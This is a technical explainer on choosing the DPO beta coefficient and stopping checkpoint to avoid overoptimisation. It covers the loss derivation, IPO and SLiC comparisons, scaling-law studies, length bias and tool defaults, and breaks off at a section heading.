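# Choosing beta and a stopping checkpoint in DPO training when overoptimisation is a risk

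## DPO, beta and overoptimisation: the basics

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on comparisons. Each comparison consists of a prompt, two answers and a label showing which answer a person or another model preferred. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler way to pursue the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first train a separate reward model, then use reinforcement learning to raise the language model's score on it. DPO replaces both stages with one loss function. It remains in use. In *Lecture 6* of his course on RLHF and post-training, Lambert lists Olmo 3, SmolLM 3, Nemotron 3 and LFM2 among the models trained with DPO or a close variant, although he regards it as a way to get a good model but not the best one.

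Anyone who runs DPO must choose beta, the coefficient that sets how strongly training ties the model to its starting point, and decide which checkpoint to keep. The training loss is not enough to make either choice, because it can keep falling after the model's answers stop improving and start getting worse.

### From preference pairs to a loss

DPO normally starts from a model that has gone through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a pretrained model to reproduce good example answers. A frozen copy of this model serves as the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, while training changes a second copy, $\pi_\theta$. The notation $\pi(y \mid x)$ means the probability that a model gives to the whole answer $y$ after the prompt $x$. This probability multiplies the probabilities of the answer's tokens (words or pieces of words), so it is tiny for any long answer, and practitioners work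 with its logarithm.

Each preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. RLHF and DPO usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which every answer has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$ and a labeller prefers answer 1 to answer 2 with probability $\sigma(r_1 - r_2)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, and a reward 1 higher for answer 1 gives 0.73.

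RLHF fits a reward model to the pairs and then looks for the language model that maximises

$$\text{average of } r(x,y) \;-\; \beta \cdot \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where the average runs over prompts and over answers that the model itself writes. The KL divergence is the average of $\log \big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over those same answers. It is zero when the two models agree completely, and it grows as the trained model puts probability where the reference model put little. Its unit, with natural logarithms, is the nat. Beta is therefore a price: each nat of divergence costs beta units of reward. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for charging it. The penalty keeps the model near the answers on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety where the model might otherwise collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

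This objective has an exact solution. Dividing it by beta and flipping its sign turns the task into minimising the average of

$$\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}.$$

The denominator is not yet a probability distribution, because its values over all answers do not sum to 1. Dividing it by that sum, $Z(x)$, makes it one. The expression then equals a KL divergence plus a term that the model cannot affect, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum, zero, only when the two distributions coincide. The best model is therefore

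$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

The formula multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by exp(reward/beta), then rescales the results so that they sum to 1. If one answer's reward is one unit higher than another's, its probability relative to the other's rises by a factor of about 2.7 when beta is 1 and about 22,000 when beta is 0.1.

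Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a language model, since it is a sum over every possible answer. DPO avoids the need. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x),$$

and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the $Z(x)$ terms cancel. The trained model now takes the place of the ideal one. Call the logarithm of its probability for an answer, minus the logarithm of the reference model's, the log-ratio of that answer, and write $h_w$ for the log-ratio of the preferred answer and $h_l$ for that of the rejected one. The loss on a single pair is then

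$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(h_w - h_l)\big).$$

Training lowers the average of this quantity over the dataset. It needs no reward model, and the language model generates no text while it trains.

Most DPO terms come from this formula. An answer's implicit reward is beta times its log-ratio. The reward margin is the preferred answer's implicit reward minus the rejected answer's. Implicit reward accuracy is the share of pairs with a positive margin. The preference loss is the DPO loss averaged over a set of pairs, and it is a held-out loss when the model did not train on those pairs.

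The DPO loss contains no KL term. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the KL constraint enters only implicitly, through the reference model. The loss compares the trained and reference models on the two answers in each pair, but doesn't measure how far they differ on answers the trained model would generate itself.

### One pair with numbers

This example uses a single pair and a beta of 0.1, the default in the original DPO paper. Before the first training step, the trained and reference models are identical, so both log-ratios and the margin are 0, and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69.

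Suppose that later in training the log-ratio is +2 for the preferred answer and −8 for the rejected one. The trained model is now about 7.4 times as likely as the reference model to give the preferred answer, and about one three-thousandth as likely to give the rejected one. The implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.8, so the margin is 1.0 and the loss is $-\log \sigma(1.0)$, about 0.31. The table adds two variations.

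| Beta | Log-ratio, preferred | Log-ratio, rejected | Reward margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | +2 | −8 | 1.0 | 0.31 |
| 0.1 | −5 | −15 | 1.0 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | +2 | −8 | 5.0 | 0.007 |

In the third row, the preferred answer has become about 150 times less likely than it was at the start, but the loss is the same as in the second row. Lambert describes this as a subtle risk of DPO, because the loss depends only on the margin and training can lower it by reducing the probability of the rejected answer faster than that of the preferred one. The fourth row describes the same model as the second, scored with a different beta.

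A gradient step on the loss raises the log-probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, weighted by beta times $\sigma(-\text{margin})$. The sigmoid factor is 0.5 at the start and 0.27 once the margin is 1.0. It shrinks as the margin grows but never reaches zero, so training keeps pushing the two log-probabilities apart even on pairs that the model already orders correctly.

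### Overoptimisation with a separate reward model

Overoptimisation is easiest to see in RLHF, where the training target is visibly separate from the real goal. The language model is trained against a reward model, which is a proxy for human judgement. According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, and a language model trained hard enough against the proxy will end up giving answers that score well for the wrong reasons. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the example of a model that drifts towards needlessly long answers, which score well but are less useful to the reader.

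In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect using a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers, because human labels are expensive. They generated 100,000 comparisons with the gold model, held out a tenth for testing, and trained smaller proxy reward models on the rest. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored the results with both the proxy and the gold model. As KL divergence from the initial model increased, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose to a peak and then fell.

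One of their two optimisation methods was best-of-n sampling, in which the model generates n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is kept. The gain in gold score followed the curve $d(a - b\,d)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence and $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the proxy. The gain peaks at $d = a/2b$ and returns to zero at twice that $d$, which is four times the KL divergence. The curve for reinforcement learning, $d(a - b \log d)$, also rises and then falls.

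More comparisons improve the proxy, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and found that the best attainable gold reward grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of that number. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well. On either curve, someone who cannot multiply their dataset many times over would gain more from finding that peak than from raising it with more data.

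### Why DPO can overoptimise too

DPO can overoptimise even though it has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit. In the original DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues noticed a slight late drop in win rate in one of their runs and asked whether it was overoptimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) later reported that quality rose and then fell during training with DPO and two related methods, often within the first epoch.

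The derivation shows that DPO still has a proxy reward, an implicit one that is fitted to the preference pairs and built from the probabilities of the same model that will answer users. In RLHF, an error in the reward model causes harm when reinforcement learning steers the language model towards it, whereas in DPO the error is in the language model's own probabilities as soon as training produces it. The fit typically rests on two answers per prompt, but training also changes the probabilities of the enormous number of other answers the model could write, because the probabilities of all possible answers must sum to 1.

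*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a model that has just three possible answers. The reference model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The data contain one comparison, in which B beats A, and C never appears. Training can then lower the probabilities of both A and B, with A's falling further, and the lost probability goes to C. The table gives hypothetical figures for two possible outcomes.

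| | A | B | C | Loss at beta 0.1 | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Outcome 1 | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.645 | 0.08 |
| Outcome 2 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.645 | 0.37 |

In both outcomes B is twice as likely as A, so the margin and the DPO loss are the same. But in outcome 1 the most likely answer is the one that won the comparison, while in outcome 2 it is one that appeared in no comparison. The KL penalty in the original objective would differ between the two outcomes.

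Rafailov and colleagues (2024) prove more generally that, under certain conditions, infinitely many models minimise the loss while placing probability on answers outside the data. Contradictory labels on the same two answers can satisfy these conditions. They also trained a small network on a toy decision tree with a single preference pair, and DPO and related methods moved substantial probability onto paths that were not in the data. The toy case was designed to exaggerate the effect, and its DPO results were noisy across runs. It shows that the loss permits this drift, but how much occurs in a large model trained on tens of thousands of pairs has to be measured.

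Some drift is useful, because a model that never moved away from the answers in its data could hardly improve on them. In the 2024 experiments, win rates first rose as the probability of the preferred answers fell, and dropped only later. Im and colleagues partly explain this. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after DPO, most tokens had log-ratios between about −2.5 and 2.5, while the lowest log-ratio in an answer was typically near −10. Much of the fall in an answer's probability came from a few outlying tokens, which is compatible with better text overall.

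Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, describe the same weakness in terms of uncertainty. Suppose the data suggest that one answer is slightly better than another, but the estimate for the first is much less certain. A cautious chooser would take the second. DPO and standard RLHF both favour the first because they treat the estimated reward as exact. The least certain estimates tend to be for answers unlike those in the data, and further training can make these answers more common.

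### The choice that has to be made

Each training step updates the model on a small batch of pairs. An epoch is one pass through the whole dataset. The 2024 study used 92,000 pairs in batches of 128, so an epoch took about 720 steps. A checkpoint is a copy of the model's weights saved at some step, and a run can save as many as storage allows.

The candidates therefore form a grid, with beta along one side and checkpoints along the other. Rafailov and colleagues tried seven values of beta and evaluated each run at the end of the epoch and at four earlier points, giving 35 candidate models for every loss function and model size. A practitioner may have far fewer candidates but must still choose one.

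Comparing candidates requires a measure of how good their answers are. In one experiment in the original DPO paper, a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, so the measurement was exact. Ordinary tasks have no such function, so the usual substitute is a judge, which is a person or a strong language model that reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The win rate is the share of prompts on which the judge prefers the candidate's answer to a fixed opponent's. Rafailov and colleagues report that their DPO model won about 61% of comparisons against human-written summaries of Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as judge, and that they had not meaningfully tuned beta for that result.

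The choices of beta and checkpoint are not independent. Gao and colleagues used no KL penalty in most of their runs, but when they varied its strength under reinforcement learning, the gold score depended only on how far the model had moved, and a stronger penalty had much the same effect as stopping earlier. They caution that this result may be sensitive to other training settings. It also can't be assumed to hold for DPO, which controls the distance only through its effect on the preference pairs. Still, the result is a reason to record each candidate's KL divergence from the reference model alongside its beta and step.

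## What beta controls and how far a run moves from its reference model

Practitioners choose beta before DPO training starts, but can measure the KL divergence from the reference model only once they have a checkpoint. Lowering beta usually increases that divergence, but the learning rate, number of steps, loss function and model size also affect it, so the two are separate even though people often speak of them as one setting.

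### A price in the ideal objective, a distance in a real run

For a preference pair, the gap is the preferred answer's log-ratio minus the rejected answer's, and the reward margin is beta times the gap. Under the KL-penalised objective, the ideal model's gap equals the difference between the two answers' rewards, divided by beta. For fixed rewards, beta therefore determines the ideal gap exactly.

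The DPO loss has the same target. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that a logistic loss of this kind reaches its minimum when the margin for each pair equals the log-odds of the preference. If 80% of labellers prefer one answer, the log-odds are log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. Dividing by beta gives an ideal gap of 2.8 nats at a beta of 0.5, 13.9 nats at 0.1 and 139 nats at 0.01.

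A real run may stop well short of that gap or go well past it. Every gap starts at zero and changes only a little with each step, so a run at beta 0.01 may finish its epoch long before it reaches 139 nats. Overshooting is possible because datasets often have only one label per pair. A single label makes the observed preference 100%, even if a larger group of labellers would have been split, and the log-odds of 100% are infinite. Opposite labels on similar pairs push the shared weights in opposite directions, but they are not guaranteed to balance at the right gap.

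The gap also does not determine the KL divergence. In the earlier three-answer example, two models had the same gap but KL divergences of 0.08 and 0.37 nats.

The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) derives the gradient of the KL-penalised objective used in reinforcement learning. The gradient weights the change in each sampled answer's log-probability by the reward minus beta times the log-ratio. With a reward of 1 and a beta of 0.1, that weight is zero when the log-ratio is 10 nats and negative above that. Beta therefore limits drift in whatever answers the model currently produces. DPO has no matching term, and its push on a pair weakens as the gap between the two answers' log-ratios grows but never changes direction.

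The effect of a larger beta depends on how a paper defines it, so comparing papers requires checking each one's definition. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) multiplies the KL term by 1/beta, so a larger beta there means less restraint. *The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) uses the standard DPO loss but describes a larger beta as "higher alignment pressure". That fits the first training steps, when the gradient is proportional to beta, but in the ideal objective a larger beta keeps the model closer to its reference. The same paper reports that two training paths ending at an identical beta produced measurably different margins on a fixed set of test items, which shows that beta alone does not determine the final model.

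A practitioner can estimate the KL divergence by averaging the log-ratios of answers sampled from the trained model. Each log-ratio is summed over the whole answer, so it grows with length. An average of 0.1 nats per token adds up to 3 nats over a 30-token summary and 30 nats over a 300-token reply. This makes KL figures from different tasks hard to compare.

### Where the push fades

Write $g$ for the gap. The gradient of the DPO loss on one pair is

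$$-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta g)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big].$$

The factor $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta g)$ is the pair's weight, and the table shows how it changes as the gap widens.

| Beta | Gap at which the margin is 1 | Weight at the start | Weight at a gap of 10 nats | Weight at a gap of 100 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 nats | 0.25 | 0.0033 | effectively 0 |
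| 0.1 | 10 nats | 0.05 | 0.027 | 0.0000045 |
| 0.01 | 100 nats | 0.005 | 0.0048 | 0.0027 |

The weight falls to 54% of its starting value at a gap of 1/beta, 24% at twice that gap and 9% at three times. The decline is gradual, but 1/beta is a reasonable marker for where it begins to matter. That gap is 10 nats at a beta of 0.1 and 100 nats at 0.01.

Early in training, runs at a beta of 0.1 and 0.01 take nearly the same steps under optimisers such as Adam or RMSProp, which most language-model training uses, even though the first gradient at 0.01 is a tenth of the gradient at 0.1. These optimisers divide each parameter's gradient by a running measure of its recent size. Multiplying every gradient by ten also multiplies that measure by ten, so the step hardly changes. With plain gradient descent, the lower beta would make training slower. The two runs separate once many gaps approach 10 nats.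 From then on, the run at 0.1 gives less and less weight to pairs it has already pulled apart, while the run at 0.01 keeps widening their gaps.

The optimiser's rescaling also undoes part of the fade in pair weights. If the weight on every pair halved at the same time, the optimiser would soon bring its steps back to their old size. The fade therefore acts mainly by shifting influence from pairs with wide gaps to those that the model still orders wrongly or only just orders correctly. A high beta can change where a run goes without stopping it.

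This is why beta interacts with the learning rate and the number of steps. Suppose, as a simplification, that a run widens the typical gap by 0.05 nats per step for 720 steps, reaching 36 nats. At a beta of 0.1, the run passes 10 nats after 200 steps, so beta affects most of it. At 0.01, the weight at 36 nats is still 82% of its starting value. Lowering beta to 0.001 would raise that figure to 98% and produce almost the same model, whereas doubling the learning rate would move the model roughly twice as far from the reference. A beta that worked well in one sweep is only known to work with that sweep's learning rate and training length.

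### Near-deterministic preferences and the case for IPO

A well-known objection to DPO is based on the infinite log-odds of a one-sided preference. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) consider an answer that is always preferred to another. The Bradley–Terry model can fit that preference only with an infinite difference in reward. No finite penalty on divergence can offset that difference, so the optimal model gives the losing answer zero probability at any beta. The KL constraint becomes weaker as preferences become more one-sided.

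Small samples make the problem worse. Even when the true preference is 80%, three independent labels would all favour the better answer about half the time, giving an estimate of 100%.

RLHF has the same flaw in theory. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that in practice developers regularise the reward model, so it never fits those infinite rewards, and that this underfitting keeps the final language model near the reference. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection.

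They trace the trouble to what DPO and RLHF maximise, which is in effect the log-odds of winning a comparison. Going from 50% to 60% adds 0.41 to the log-odds, while going from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3. Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), maximises the probability of winning, which cannot exceed 1, minus the same KL penalty. They show that this amounts to minimising a squared loss on each pair,

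$$\Big(g - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2.$$

The IPO loss gives every pair the same target gap, which is 5 nats when beta is 0.1 and 50 nats when beta is 0.01. Once a gap exceeds the target, the gradient reverses and training narrows the gap again. (The IPO paper writes tau for beta.)

In a simple example, there are only two possible answers, the reference model gives each a probability of one half, and the first always wins. DPO's optimum gives the first answer a probability of 1 at every beta. IPO's optimum gives it a probability of $\sigma(1/(2\beta))$, which is 0.51 at a beta of 10, 0.62 at 1 and 0.993 at 0.1, so beta again controls how far the optimum is from the reference model.

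Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also trained small models with three possible answers, using the Adam optimiser for 18,000 steps and repeating each experiment with ten random seeds. In one dataset, the first answer beat the other two and the second beat the third. DPO put all the probability on the first answer at every beta they tried, while IPO stayed near the reference model when beta was high. These models could store a separate value for each answer and trained until they settled, whereas a language model shares its weights across tens of thousands of prompts and may stop after a few hundred steps. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point to early stopping as a way to limit this kind of overfitting, and they left tests on language models to later work.

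IPO sets the same target for every pair, however clear the preference is. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out that this strengthens training on pairs whose true margin is small and weakens it on pairs whose true margin is large. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) objects that IPO controls the ratio between two answers without keeping either one near its reference probability. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that, as with DPO, infinitely many models can minimise the loss when one answer never appears in the data. IPO can stop the gap between two answers from growing indefinitely, but it does not prevent probability from shifting to answers outside the data.

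### The 2024 sweep

Rafailov and colleagues tested the argument on language models in a sweep of 63 runs. They used three sizes of Pythia, a family of openly available models, with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. After supervised fine-tuning on Reddit summaries, they trained each size with every combination of three losses and seven betas, for one epoch on 92,000 preference pairs. All runs used RMSProp, with a learning rate of 0.0000005 after 150 warm-up steps.

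The three losses were DPO, IPO and SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration). In the sweep, each was a function of the margin $\beta g$, but they treat a margin of 1 differently.

| Loss | Formula, with $m = \beta g$ | Push below a margin of 1 | Push above a margin of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | $-\log \sigma(m)$ | fades gradually | goes on fading, never reaches zero |
| IPO | $(m-1)^2$ | shrinks steadily to zero | reverses |
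| SLiC | $\max(0,\,1-m)$ | constant | zero |

IPO's target gap in this version is 1/beta, twice the target in the original IPO paper. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025) uses the original target of 1/(2 beta). At a beta of 0.1, the target gap may therefore be 5 or 10 nats, depending on the code.

Rafailov and colleagues had each model summarise 256 held-out posts at a sampling temperature of 1.0. GPT-4 Turbo compared each summary with the one in the dataset, in random order to offset the judge's known position bias. They plotted the win rate against the square root of the KL divergence.

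Under all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Four earlier checkpoints from each run showed a similar pattern. With weak constraints, the best checkpoint often came within the first quarter of the epoch, which the section on training length discusses.

With 256 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so any single measurement could be well off. The main evidence for the hump is that it recurs across losses and model sizes.

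The 1B model reached much higher KL divergences than the larger models at the same settings, performed worse, and began to overoptimise almost immediately. The 6.9B model was less prone to overoptimisation. A beta tuned on a small model to save money may therefore lead to a quite different KL divergence on a large one.

The results support part of the IPO argument. IPO generally ended at lower KL divergences than DPO for the same beta and seemed less prone to overoptimisation, showing little or none with the 6.9B model. But under all three losses, including DPO, the KL divergence after one epoch of training clearly depended on beta, even though DPO's optimum may not depend on it when preferences are deterministic.

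SLiC stops widening the gap between a pair's two responses once the margin reaches 1, yet it performed much like DPO, so the lack of a stopping point cannot be the whole reason DPO overoptimises. Unlike both, IPO shrinks gaps that exceed its target, and that may matter more.

An experiment in the original DPO paper also shows that deterministic labels need not ruin a finite DPO run. Rafailov and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews. A sentiment classifier determined which review in each pair was preferred, so the labels were fully deterministic. They ran DPO at betas of 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5, measuring the true reward and the KL divergence every 100 steps. DPO earned more reward at a given KL divergence than PPO, the standard reinforcement learning method, even when PPO trained on the true reward. The comparison did not include IPO.

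In theory, a low beta might do harm beyond letting the model move further, because one overrated token can inflate the value of everything that leads to it. In an appendix to the 2024 study, Rafailov and colleagues treat the trained model as assigning a value to every possible next token. The value of a partly written answer is then a soft maximum of those values, weighted by the reference model's probabilities. Suppose two next tokens are equally likely under the reference model and both have a true value of 0, but the trained model assigns one of them a value of 1. The partial answer's value is then 0.62 when beta is 1, 0.93 when beta is 0.1 and 0.99 when beta is 0.01.

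This is an interpretation of DPO that the sweep did not test directly. A high beta also does not seem to remove the underlying problem. In a toy decision tree, probability moved to paths outside the data at betas of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5.

### Length as a shortcut

Answer length is a plausible cause of the decline, since people and model judges often favour longer answers and DPO can exaggerate that bias. Rafailov and colleagues tested this by adding a length correction to the training objective of the 2.8B model. The correction changed the relationship between win rate and KL divergence, but win rate still rose and then fell, and this pattern may even have become more pronounced. The corrected model did better once they adjusted win rates for length, but it fell behind the standard model where the KL constraint was lower. Length therefore explains at most part of the decline, and a practitioner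 who controls it still has to look for the peak in win rate.

They also measured how much of what a model had learned was a preference for length. For each model size and checkpoint, they took the model's own answers to held-out prompts and fitted a straight line predicting an answer's log-ratio from its length. Length explained a much larger share of the variation for the 1B model than for the two larger models, and at every model size it explained more when the KL budget was small.

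They hypothesise that a model with little capacity, or little room to move from its reference model, relies on the simplest features in the data. If so, a high beta limits how far the model moves, but a larger share of that movement may go into changing the length of its responses. Staying close to the reference model therefore doesn't guarantee that the model has learned the right thing.

### A curve for the hump

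Rafailov and colleagues found that the curve Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning also described their own win rates:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d),$$

where $d$ is again the square root of the KL divergence. Rafailov and colleagues print the fitted constant $b$ as a beta, but it has nothing to do with DPO's beta. It describes how quickly the gains run out, and nobody can set it before training.

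The slope of the curve is $a - b\log d - b$. Setting it to zero gives $\log d = a/b - 1$, so the peak lies at

$$d^* = \exp(a/b - 1).$$

Substituting this back gives a peak height of $b\,d^*$. Suppose $R$ is the gain in win rate over the reference model, in percentage points, and the fit gives $a = 7$ and $b = 3$. Then $d^* = \exp(4/3)$, about 3.8, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 14.4 nats, and the gain there is 11.4 points. The gain would be 9.8 points at 4 nats, 8.0 points at 50 nats and zero at 106 nats.

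The shape around the peak does not depend on the constants. At $k$ times the best $d$, the model keeps a share $k(1 - \log k)$ of the maximum gain. A quadratic in $d$ fitted the sweep's win rates about as well, and if it also starts from zero gain, the share is $k(2-k)$. The table compares the two shares.

| KL divergence relative to the peak | Share of maximum gain, logarithmic curve | Share of maximum gain, quadratic in $d$ |
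|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 85% | 75% |
| One half | 95% | 91% |
| Equal | 100% | 100% |
| Double | 92% | 83% |
| Four times | 61% | 0% |

On both curves, overshooting the peak by a given factor does more harm than stopping short of it by the same factor. Both curves are also fairly flat near the peak. In the worked example, every model between about 4 and 30 nats is within 2 points of the best, which is less than the standard error from 256 prompts. A sweep of that size can rule out models well past the peak but cannot locate the peak exactly. When two candidates have similar win rates, the one with the lower KL divergence is the safer choice. Rafailov and colleagues made the related point in the original DPO paper that a slightly higher reward is not necessarily worth a much higher KL divergence.

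The curves differ most at four times the KL divergence of the peak, where one predicts that more than half of the gain remains and the other predicts that none does. Since both fitted the data about equally well, neither is reliable at KL divergences beyond those in the sweep. Both fitted better than a quadratic in the KL divergence itself, which had about twice the typical error of the logarithmic curve. The constants also vary with the model and the amount of data, so a practitioner has to train and judge several candidates before fitting a curve.

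### Evidence since the sweep

Rafailov and colleagues ran a smaller check with Gemma 2 2B, a Google model, on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues. DPO and SLiC again showed overoptimisation across different betas, so the hump was not limited to Pythia or to summaries. The team lacked the computing power to test models above 6.9B. The trend from 1B to 6.9B suggests that larger models may be less prone to overoptimisation, but three sizes from one family are weak evidence about a model ten times as large.

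*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) also used the Reddit summaries, training for two epochs with three random seeds. At a beta of 0.01, most existing methods still overoptimised, including some with regularisation added to prevent it. The paper's own method, IS-DPO, reweights the training examples to compensate for the current model not having written them. It stayed at a much lower KL divergence at a beta of 0.01 and avoided the decline in performance. At 0.1, it moved further from the reference model than the other methods did and performed better. The same beta can therefore lead to very different distances from the reference model under different losses, so a recommended beta means little unless the loss is also specified.

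Performance can also decline with losses that don't use a reference model, such as SimPO, which compares only the trained model's own probabilities of the two answers. *AlphaDPO* (2024) evaluated SimPO and its own method at four checkpoints each, and reported that performance fell with both as the KL divergence grew, though only modestly with its own method. The last checkpoint may therefore not be the best, even with a method built to limit this decline.

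*KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes humped curves as common in methods of this family. Its experiments on Anthropic's dialogues used betas of 0.5, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01. The best result from its DPO variant, which adjusts the KL penalty during training, was better than the best from standard DPO. A better loss can therefore raise the peak, but practitioners still have to search for the settings that reach it.

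The same paper draws on earlier work for a way to explore nearby betas without retraining. In the ideal formula, an answer's log-ratio is its reward divided by beta, plus a constant for each prompt, so doubling beta halves the differences between log-ratios. Someone who has trained a model at a beta of 0.1 can therefore approximate one trained at 0.2 by adding half of each token's log-ratio to the reference model's log-probability and rescaling the resulting probabilities to sum to 1. This requires running both models during generation. It is only an approximation, because a finite run does not reach the ideal solution and the formula applies to whole answers, not single tokens. It also scales the run's mistakes and improvements together. But it can indicate whether a more conservative model would win more comparisons before another training run.

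## Why the best beta differs between datasets and models

For standard DPO, a beta of 0.1 is a sensible first value, and several current tools use it as their default. It is less safe as a final value, because the better settings in published experiments have sometimes been well below 0.1 and sometimes above it. Those settings depended on how clearly the two answers in each pair differed, on the reference model and on how the software defined the loss.

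### Settings in current tools

Thinking Machines' *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)*, part of the documentation for its Tinker training service, recommends starting with a beta of 0.1 and notes that higher values are more conservative.

AWS's advice on beta varies across SageMaker, its machine-learning service. For Amazon's Nova models, AWS's *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)* allows betas from 0.001 to 0.5 and recommends starting at 0.1. For SageMaker's serverless option, AWS's *DPO* allows 0.001 to 0.1, and the sample code uses 0.01. For training on a cluster, AWS's *HyperPod Slurm cluster DPO tutorial (GPU)* lists a default of 0.1.

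Hugging Face searched a wider range of betas, from 0.01 to 0.99, while developing SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters. A beta of 0.1 gave the best results (*The Smol Training Playbook*, 2025).

| Tool or model | Beta | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tinker | Start at 0.1 | 0.000001 to 0.00001 |
| SageMaker, Nova models | 0.001 to 0.5, start at 0.1 | 0.00001 in the sample settings |
| SageMaker, serverless | 0.001 to 0.1, with 0.01 in the sample code | 0.00001 in the sample code |
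| SmolLM3 | 0.1, from a scan of 0.01 to 0.99 | 0.000001 |

AWS's samples and Hugging Face's SmolLM3 training both use a beta of 0.1, but AWS's learning rate is ten times higher. A higher learning rate can move a model further from its reference model at the same beta, so the two setups agree less than the shared value suggests.

The serverless option also uses the name `adam_beta` for DPO's beta, although the parameter has nothing to do with the Adam optimiser. Adam has two separate betas, which control its running averages. The Nova settings contain both kinds, with optimiser betas of 0.9 and 0.999 in one block and a DPO beta of 0.1 in another.

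For Nova, AWS suggests lowering beta if the model does not seem to learn the preferences well enough. If the model already moves too far from the reference model at 0.1, the user needs a higher beta, but 0.1 is the serverless option's upper limit. A user who gets the best result at that limit can still lower the learning rate or keep an earlier checkpoint.

### What two scans add

The SmolLM3 scan supports a beta of 0.1 only for one model, one learning rate and APO-zero, a variant of DPO. Hugging Face chose APO-zero because it had raised scores on an instruction-following benchmark by 15 to 20 percentage points over the SFT model. SmolLM3 can answer directly or write out a long chain of reasoning first. Across several betas, scores changed little for direct answers but more with extended reasoning. A beta of 0.1 gave the best score in both modes, and lower values left the model worse than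 it had been before preference training.

The playbook's explanation of this result reverses the effect of beta. It says lower values keep the model close to its reference, and concludes that fitting the preference data matters more than staying close. In the standard loss, lower values let the model move further from the reference. If beta works the same way in APO-zero, the low-beta runs did badly because the model moved too far, which is a reason to keep it closer. The mistake doesn't affect the measured scores, but a reader who followed the explanation would change beta in the wrong direction when trying to fix a run.

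In many of the SmolLM3 preference pairs, the two answers were also unusually easy to tell apart. To get pairs with reasoning, Hugging Face generated the preferred answers with Qwen3-32B and the rejected ones with Qwen3-0.6B, a model about one fiftieth of the size. A beta that suits such pairs may be too high for pairs whose answers are similar in quality.

*Comparing Preference Alignment Algorithms* describes an earlier Hugging Face scan that trained the SFT version of Zephyr on UltraFeedback and OpenHermes 2.5 on OpenOrca data. It trained each model with DPO, IPO and KTO, which treats each answer on its own as desirable or undesirable. The scan held the learning rate fixed and tried ten betas (0.01, then 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1) for each model and method, making 60 runs in total.

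The team included 0.01 because they had found that such a small value could work well in certain configurations, which rules out treating 0.1 as a lower limit. The spacing of the scan is less useful as a model for other searches, because nine of the ten values lie within a factor of nine of each other and none lies between 0.01 and 0.1. The scan would have missed a best value of 0.03.

### Pairs that are easy or hard to tell apart

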